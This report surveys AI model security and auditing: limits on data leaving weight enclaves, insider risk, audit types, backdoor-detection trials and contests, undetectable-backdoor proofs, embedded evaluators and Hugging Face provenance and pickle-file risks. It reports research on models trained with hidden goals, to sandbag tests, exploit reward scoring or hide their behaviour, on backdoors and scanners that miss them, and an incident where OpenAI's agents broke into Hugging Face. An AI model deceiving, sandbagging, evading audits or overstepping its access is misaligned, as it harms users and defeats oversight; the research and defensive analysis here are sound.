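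A thief could copy one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

If stealing the whole model takes nine days, the delay helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it in that time. The developer therefore needs alerts for unusual traffic, and staff who respond to them and have the authority to cut the connection. The developer can also try to detect a thief by leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, although RAND reports that many experts doubt such traps work.

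A thief can make detection harder by using only part of the available bandwidth. At 1 megabit a second, copying a terabyte would take about 93 days, but the traffic might look like normal use.

A thief could shorten the delay by compressing the model. If the original file stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits, as people do to run models on their own computers, would shrink it to a quarter of the size. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and stealing only some of them might be enough. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size. The table applies these assumptions to the two speeds above and to three limits based on RAND's examples.

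| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 terabyte) | 4-bit copy (250 gigabytes) | One-tenth of the file (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2 days | 22 hours |
| 50 staff accounts, each with 1 gigabyte a month | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 50 gigabytes a year in total | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
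| 400 kilobytes an hour in total | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |

The lowest limits, unlike the 10-megabit one, make theft too slow to be useful. At 400 kilobytes an hour, copying even a tenth of the file takes 29 years, and the model will be obsolete before the thief has a useful part of it. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce a cap so low that theft is impractical even if nobody detects it. Monitoring, which is essential at 10 megabits a second, then becomes a second line of defence.

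Even 400 kilobytes an hour, or nearly 900 bits a second, is more than a person can read. RAND estimates that people read at about 100 bits a second. A researcher who needs only text results could work within the limit, but one who needs to download large files for analysis could not.

A thief can also get around a cap by using several connections at once. With ten connections, each limited to 10 megabits a second, copying the terabyte would take 22 hours instead of nine days. The limit has to apply to all connections together, as RAND requires at SL4. Even then, it doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or stealing a forgotten copy from a less secure server. RAND's experts estimated that leading state agencies would have a better than 80% chance of exploiting extra copies of sensitive data at an average technology company.

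In its example for SL3, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the suggested total, so a developer would need to enforce the total as well as the individual quotas.

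The experts disagreed sharply over whether traffic limits are practical. Some thought developers could use them without much disruption, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Their practicality depends partly on what the system does. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's example for SL4 allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 250 words a second shared among all users of that protected copy, far too little for a popular chatbot.

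Limits on outgoing traffic suit training better than serving customers, because a training system mostly takes in data and keeps its checkpoints inside, so it has much less to send out. For systems that must send more, Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave first, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its final answer. Their method assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs. If useful models became much smaller, traffic limits would protect them less.

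### What developers say they have in place

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies by 2023 that tied safety measures to a model's capabilities. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security. Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it announced stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described more than 100 security controls, including:

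- approval by two people for access to weights;
- stricter procedures for making changes to its systems;
- software that lets only approved programs run on staff computers;
- preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, similar to those in RAND's SL3. Anthropic's level 3 belongs to a separate scale, however, and also covers misuse of the model by customers. The announcement is not a claim that the weights would be safe from a leading intelligence agency.

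Anthropic wrote this description itself, and the number of controls does not show how well they work. To judge the traffic limits, an outsider would need to know the permitted rate, the size of the weights and whether the limits cover every connection. They would also need to try to get around two-person approval to see how well it works. RAND expects outside testing from SL2 upwards. At SL3, it wants testers to have employee credentials and access to the system's design and code so that they can imitate an insider.

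In a fuller report, Anthropic also reserves the right to revise its protections, or to turn them off for a model that turns out not to need them. This is reasonable, since strict controls are expensive and some models pose little risk. But customers and regulators can't assume that a control announced in May 2025 applies unchanged to a later model.

Contributors to the SL5 draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues say that a contributor's name does not imply endorsement. It also does not show that the contributor's company uses the controls. The draft describes what developers would need in future, so it can't be used to compare the three companies' current controls.

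In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker called this a personal estimate and said no company had stated it publicly. If it was right, most developers could probably have stopped opportunistic thieves at that time, but not a determined criminal group or a well-placed employee. The estimate is too old to show where any of them stand today.

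### Slower research and permanent exceptions

Strict controls slow research. Many popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need direct access to all the weights. RAND acknowledges that these tools don't meet its requirements for SL3, so a developer would have to rebuild them or move the work to an isolated room. At SL4, widely used machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many other packages.

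The SL5 draft would change daily work even more. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program would need testing and a signature first. A test that now takes minutes might have to wait for a reviewer.

Training across several sites might become impossible. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and staff would have to use encrypted drives to carry any data above the traffic limit. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues raise the idea of exchanging training updates by drive once a day, but they call it speculative. They ask engineers for better solutions and say that new evidence could change the requirements.

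RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. At a start-up of 60, the SL3 minimum would be two in every five employees. A small company could more sensibly rent secure systems or avoid building models that need this much protection.

These drawbacks create pressure for exceptions. Suppose a long training run crashes at night and the engineer on duty needs to inspect a checkpoint. A manager grants direct read access, and the engineer fixes the fault. Unless someone remembers to remove the permission, the engineer can still copy checkpoints a year later. The company's systems may then allow direct access that its written policy forbids.

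An expiry date on every exception would prevent much of this. The company could also keep a list of active exceptions and require a second person to approve each renewal. At SL5, RAND rules out emergency exceptions. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even if the system is down. Few commercial developers would accept that rule for every model, so they need to decide in advance which models justify it.

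A strict rule can also backfire if the approved method is too slow. Researchers under pressure may copy a checkpoint to a more convenient place where neither the traffic limits nor the logs apply. Developers can reduce this risk by building good restricted tools before they remove direct access. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that safer interfaces would make the exact number matter less.

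### Insiders with legitimate access

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. An employee with permission to use the weights doesn't need to steal a password, and their activity may look like normal work. Restricted interfaces and traffic limits help because they also apply to trusted staff. Two-person approval helps if the second person is honest and understands the request.

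An insider who wants to poison a model may need less access than a thief. Someone who prepares data can add a few hundred documents without reading any weights or sending anything out of the network. Most controls designed for SL4 and SL5 would not affect this person. Separate write permissions, a second reviewer and a complete record of changes would be more useful.

Companies can also screen and monitor their staff. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking sensitive information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. This suggests a simple way to report concerns could help. The remaining cases apparently had no such warning, so a company can't rely on colleagues to identify a thief.

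Thiergart and colleagues propose that two authorised people be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems, and that only staff who have passed the most thorough checks be allowed to enter unescorted. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state from placing or recruiting an insider. Governments have intelligence records and legal powers that employers lack, so the draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

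## Model audits: what they can find and who carries them out

Customers and regulators who don't want to rely on a developer's own account of its security can ask for an audit. People use that word for three kinds of examination, which differ in what they could reveal about poisoning or theft.

In a model audit, testers examine the finished model by sending it inputs, inspecting its weights, or both. They might find poisoning if it changed how the model behaves or left an unusual pattern in the weights. They can't detect theft, because copying a model leaves it unchanged.

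In a pipeline audit, examiners look at how the developer made the model and who could have interfered. They compare hashes with training logs, read the records of changes, check which accounts can copy the weights, and try to get around the controls. They use signed training attestations as evidence. They could discover an unapproved dataset or an unexplained copy of a checkpoint, but they would probably miss poisoned data in an approved web crawl.

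In a certification audit, an assessor checks that a company has a working management process, with written policies, named people in charge and regular reviews. The assessor might find that nobody is responsible for security alerts, which would make theft easier, but doesn't normally investigate individual alerts or models.

Suppose an employee adds 250 poisoned documents to a dataset and copies a checkpoint to a private drive. Model auditors might find the backdoor but would never learn of the copy. Pipeline auditors could find both if the logs recorded them. A certification assessor would see that the company has a procedure for approving changes, but might check 20 past changes without picking this one. A developer's claim that it "passed an audit" therefore tells a customer little unless the developer also says which kind of audit it was.

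### Blind trials with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well model audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 trial run by Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

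The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its answers. This suggests that deeper access helps, but the evidence rests on one team's failure and doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. The teams also had no model without a hidden goal to examine, so the result can't show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

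Another 2025 trial used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access, meaning only inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify them.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a stricter method for half of them.

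An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess matched.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs access to the model's internals | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
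| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
| A method that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Access to the internals helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On these models, five tools that use the internals had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool helped much on the hardest group, where the average success rate was 22.2%.

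These results don't show that auditors can do without the weights. Some of the tools produced relevant evidence that the agent misread or failed to follow up, and a more capable auditor might use it better. To use the most successful tools, an auditor has to bypass the usual chat format or write the start of the model's answer, which a customer's chat window doesn't allow. Many developers would have to arrange that access specially. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so the test didn't measure how much that data would have helped.

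One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat. When a helper made the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The method worked because the model had learned what its trigger looked like and could reproduce it. A trigger made of random characters might be much harder to draw out this way.

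*AuditBench* also doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and if an agent's ten guesses name ten different faults, at least nine of them miss it. A researcher looking for leads can tolerate that, but a customer deciding whether to reject a model would need to know how often the agent reports a serious fault in a model that doesn't have one.

### Competitions to detect backdoors

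The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a longer series of tests that did include clean models. In its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, research teams built software to detect backdoors, also called trojans, in finished models. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes the set-up. In each round, the teams first received more than 1,000 practice models and were told which ones, about half, had backdoors. They also received a few clean example inputs for each model.

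Two approaches to finding backdoors stood out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but on large ones the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

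Neither approach transferred easily from one type of model to another. Detectors for image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also warn that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be certain the model is clean.

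Trojan detectors can flag a model that nobody has sabotaged, because models can pick up weaknesses from ordinary training data, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass behind them. An attacker can exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one, so a detector that flags it has found a real flaw but not evidence of sabotage.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find backdoors in language models, entrants knew which outputs the organisers had planted and had to work out the triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the winning team could force the planted outputs almost every time, scoring 0.987 out of 1, but scored only 0.167 for recovering the planted triggers. The team had mostly found other inputs that produced the same outputs. An auditor who makes a model misbehave therefore hasn't shown that anyone put a backdoor in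 it.

A detector's warnings are also less reliable when few of the models it checks have backdoors. If a detector catches 90% of models with backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its warnings would be correct in a contest where half the models have backdoors. On a public download site where only one in 1,000 models had a backdoor, fewer than 2% would be correct. A company could still use this detector to choose which models to investigate, but not to reject them automatically.

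### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors might not solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that certain models can contain undetectable backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

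"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures and works with any model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a hidden check that treats small details of the input as a signed message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the secret signing key, an auditor limited to black-box testing, which means sending inputs and observing outputs, has no feasible way to find an input on which the two models differ. An auditor who reads the model's code and weights might notice the added check.

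The second construction cannot be detected in a reasonable time even by auditors who have both the weights and the training data, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. It applies to simpler models that start from a large set of random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data but chooses starting numbers that only look random and contain a hidden pattern, which works as the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling these numbers from truly random ones would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

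The proofs depend on that belief and on an attacker who controls the training. Those for the second construction cover two kinds of model, "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs don't establish whether someone could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from an auditor with full access. They don't apply to an outsider who posts poisoned pages on the web and doesn't control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think such poisoning would probably leave traces that existing statistical methods can find, so it would not be undetectable in their strict sense.

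Kaneko (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* about backdoors where the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels of its poisoned training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

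Kaneko's result concerns working out a backdoor's full rule from examples already marked as triggers. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor has no such examples, so the result does not address how to detect one. It would be most useful after an attack, when a company has collected some of the inputs that set off the bad behaviour and wants to block the rest.

The main lesson of the 2022 proof for audits is that some faults have to be prevented during training because nobody can find them afterwards. In the second construction, honest records of the data and code would reveal nothing wrong. Publishing the random numbers afterwards would not help either, because they look genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. A pipeline auditor can check whether the developer used either method.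 The researchers also considered further training as a remedy, but the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

### Certificates and graded assurance

Most companies that want outside proof of their security start with established, voluntary audits. ISO 27001 certification covers the management of information security, and ISO 42001 covers the management of AI. Certification bodies examine policies and samples of evidence, but the public usually sees only the certificate. A SOC 2 Type II report, written by an accounting firm, describes whether selected controls worked over a period of months. Companies normally share it only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

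A certificate covers only the systems within its scope, so a developer could certify its customer service platform and leave out the computers on which it trains models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, addresses this in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released on 22 June 2026. Under the guidelines, auditors should accept reports such as SOC 2 and ISO 42001 as evidence, but confirm that these cover the training environment and the data pipelines. The guidelines also call for an independent assessment at least once a year.

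Some of the procedures in the guidelines come close to a full pipeline audit. Auditors should obtain a list of every model the company developed or changed during the period and compare it with the logs of training jobs, which could expose a model missing from the list. They should then check a sample of models for threat assessments, software inventories and test results, and verify that the company signs its weights and checkpoints and validates them before deployment. Other instructions only require auditors to check that a policy exists and that someone approved it, so two audits under the same guidelines could differ greatly in depth. The results go to "relevant stakeholders", which need not include the public.

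*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how safe the company is. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the higher levels, they see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation, including its protection against model theft. At the top level, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

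The proposal treats level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it for all frontier developers. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, while levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would be independent private organisations with access to model internals, training processes, internal records and staff, and they would get more access at higher levels. The board would receive a full report and the public a shorter or redacted one. None of this has a start date. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful because a buyer could ask which one an audit reached, not just whether an audit took place.

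### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and EU powers

In autumn 2026 the leading developers began letting outside researchers work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". Governments also took steps. The table lists the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who audits | What they may see | What others learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Announced 15 October 2026 |
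| OpenAI's first phase | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and staff, depending on the assessor | Reports or findings, with redactions | Agreements signed 16 November 2026 |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company | Controls, monitoring and detection systems | Auditors report to a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary |
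| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents and information on request, and the model itself | Mostly confidential | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working under those terms.

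OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying these efforts also support its commitments under the White House accord.

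President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

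Under the EU's AI Act, the developer doesn't choose the auditor. The AI Office can demand information from a developer of general-purpose models, including how it secures the most capable ones, as the Act requires. If the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

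Few of these arrangements target data poisoning or weight theft. The embedded evaluators have the deepest access, but most of them examine whether a model misbehaves or whether the company would notice. The accord's technical controls, as Business Standard describes them, also concern what a model might do, such as hacking other systems. The certificates deal directly with security, but their assessors normally see much less of the training pipeline. METR's staff at Anthropic could perhaps combine deep access with a focus on security if they chose to examine access to the weights. OpenAI's published plans don't include such a review.

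### Objections to company audits, and the replies

Critics often object that the audited company pays the auditor. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will fund the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic replies that funding standards are still unsettled and that it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

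Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone is a weak reason to dismiss a finding. The greater danger is that a company can replace an auditor that criticises it with a friendlier one. Brundage and colleagues would prohibit this, require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to supervise auditors, similar to the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could revoke their accreditation. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. These rules would do more for auditors' independence than banning fees, since few non-profits could afford to work without them.

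Limits on access are harder to defend. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for reasons including security and intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but others make the same complaint. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi calls the assessments worthwhile but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether it follows its own safety rules.

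OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. This is a reasonable concern, since an evaluator with a copy of the weights is one more person who could lose or steal them. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and taking nothing away. But the concern doesn't justify letting the company choose the interviewees, because an interview can be done without exposing any weights.

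Access also means little if the auditor can't report its findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms that followed are better than those demands. For example, Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

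METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier assessment of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company but did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate. Readers could learn METR's conclusions but could not check much of the evidence themselves.

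Auditors are also short of time and staff. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes Anthropic's arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

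A six-person audit team can't review everything a large developer does, but it could thoroughly check one narrow claim, such as whether two people approved every export of model weights in the past three months. An audit report that lists the few questions the auditors examined in full is more useful than one that covers the whole company superficially.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and systems. They suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those change. For a model audit, the developer can tie the results to the hash of the tested file, so that everyone can see when they no longer apply. A finding about access controls is harder to keep current, since an administrator can change a permission soon after the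 audit. Access controls therefore need continuous checks, and auditors need to return after an incident or a major release. Embedded evaluators help if they stay, but OpenAI's first assessments last only weeks or months.

The lack of agreed criteria affects all these arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, acknowledged in a technical report on third-party assessments that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that missing technical standards led assessors to design their studies inconsistently. Developers have begun to fill this gap themselves, for instance in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Their experience is valuable, but they have an interest in passing the assessments they help to design.

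### New York City's audit law in practice

New York City offers a test of whether mandatory audits with clear criteria work better. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

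The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Two auditors with the same data should get the same figure. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only when a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided it didn't apply or used no such tool.

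In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city department responsible. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had also relied mainly on complaints from the public.

An audit law for AI developers could avoid the first of these problems by giving companies less freedom to decide whether it covers them. The EU comes closer to this by presuming that a model is in the most capable group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Relying on complaints would probably work even worse for training pipelines than it did for hiring, because job applicants at least know they were rejected, while nobody outside a developer would notice a missing access log.

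## How widely the controls are used, and what incidents show

Outsiders can examine the files and documentation that developers publish, but not their access logs. Most data on how widely the controls are used therefore comes from Hugging Face and similar public sites. This data covers provenance records, signatures and file formats fairly well, but access controls inside companies very poorly. Incident reports add detail about how attackers got in, but only for attacks that someone discovered.

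### Records of models and datasets

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (July 2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much a user can learn about a model from its public page. From a snapshot of 2.9 million models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, on each. The tool builds an AI bill of materials from the published information and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

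Even those scores overstate how well the models are documented, because every model got twenty points for basic fields, such as the inventory's format and serial number, that the tool fills in itself. Almost every model had some text in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description instead of a placeholder. About 73% stated a licence, 39% named a dataset and 25% gave training settings.

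The 39% matters most for security because, when someone discovers poisoned data in a public dataset, users can quickly find the affected models only if the models' documentation names that dataset. A name without a version or hash is weak evidence, because it doesn't show which copy of the dataset the trainer used. Documentation named a dataset more often for models that linked to a research paper (65%) than for models that didn't (35%).

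The tool probably missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although model cards often have a section on this. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's text extraction may affect which fields appear, so the 39% could be too low as well.

Many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed copies in the GGUF format, for which Liu and Tsai found no complete conversion records. A high score therefore doesn't mean that anyone could check how a model was made.

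In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced, with the help of software, the sources, licences and history of 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning, chosen because AI developers used them widely. Tracing a licence means finding out who made the original data and who reused it. An investigator would trace poisoned data the same way, although a licence itself doesn't protect against poisoning.

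Those 1,858 datasets came in 44 collections, an average of 42 in each, so a developer who records only a collection's name may leave dozens of sources unnamed. The audit did not cover the much larger web crawls used in pretraining, where tracing every source by hand would be impossible.

### Signatures that fail

Hugging Face lets users sign commits, which are saved changes to a model's files. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found only two verified organisations with signed commits in any of their repositories. It also criticised the site's permissions, which let any organisation member with write access change every model the organisation owned. An attacker who took over one such account could alter all of those models, which least privilege should prevent.

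*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared signing on Hugging Face with signing on three sites that distribute ordinary software. The researchers checked packages from each site for signatures and tested whether each signature was sound.

| Site | What people sign | The site's approach to signing | Sound signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DockerHub | Container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run) | Provides dedicated tools | 100% |
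| Maven Central | Java packages | Requires it | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Had reduced its emphasis on it | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Changes to model repositories | Took no position | 20.2% |

The percentages are shares of existing signatures, not of all packages. On Hugging Face, about four in five signatures failed the test. A signature can fail because the public key is missing, the key has expired or the signer signed the wrong file. None of these faults proves tampering, but a user can't rely on the signature. Even a valid signature on Hugging Face covers only one set of changes, and unsigned changes may come before or after it.

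Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what leads maintainers to sign packages. Maven's requirement produced near-perfect signing rates, and maintainers who had signed a package once tended to continue. Neither news of major attacks nor new standards recommending signing had a visible effect. The comparison assumes that maintainers on different sites would otherwise behave alike, which is doubtful for Java programmers and AI researchers. Both studies predate the signatures that NVIDIA described for its model catalogue in 2025, so signing may be more common now.

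### Pickle files and the tools meant to contain them

At ten points over about two years, ending in March 2025, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. It identified formats by file extension. The sample grew from 2,296 repositories to 16,661 as the site expanded.

In the last measurement, 44.9% of the repositories contained pickle files, which can run code when someone opens them. About 21% offered models only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Users downloaded from these pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel together published over 500 pickle-only models.

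The 44.9% is only a rough guide to the danger. Many of these repositories also offer a SafeTensors copy, and a file count doesn't show which copy people load. On the other hand, *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several formats besides pickle that can carry injected code, including joblib and H5.

Developers have some technical reasons to keep older formats such as pickle. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that developers largely used unsafe formats, and it explains that SafeTensors cannot store a model's structure or the current state of its training. Someone who publishes finished weights can switch easily, but an engineer who saves a checkpoint to resume a run has to store the remaining information separately. A complete ban on pickle would therefore be harder to follow inside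 the training pipeline than at release.

PyTorch has a restricted loader that opens pickle files but allows only a short list of approved operations. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would not open. The maintainers of Flair, a text-processing library, switched the loader off so that users could open Flair's models.

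Users of those models then have to rely on scanners, which look for suspicious operations. Scanners can flag harmless models and can miss malicious ones, so users have little reason to act on their warnings. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a Flair model with more than a million downloads, but Kellas and colleagues reviewed it by hand and found it harmless. They also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

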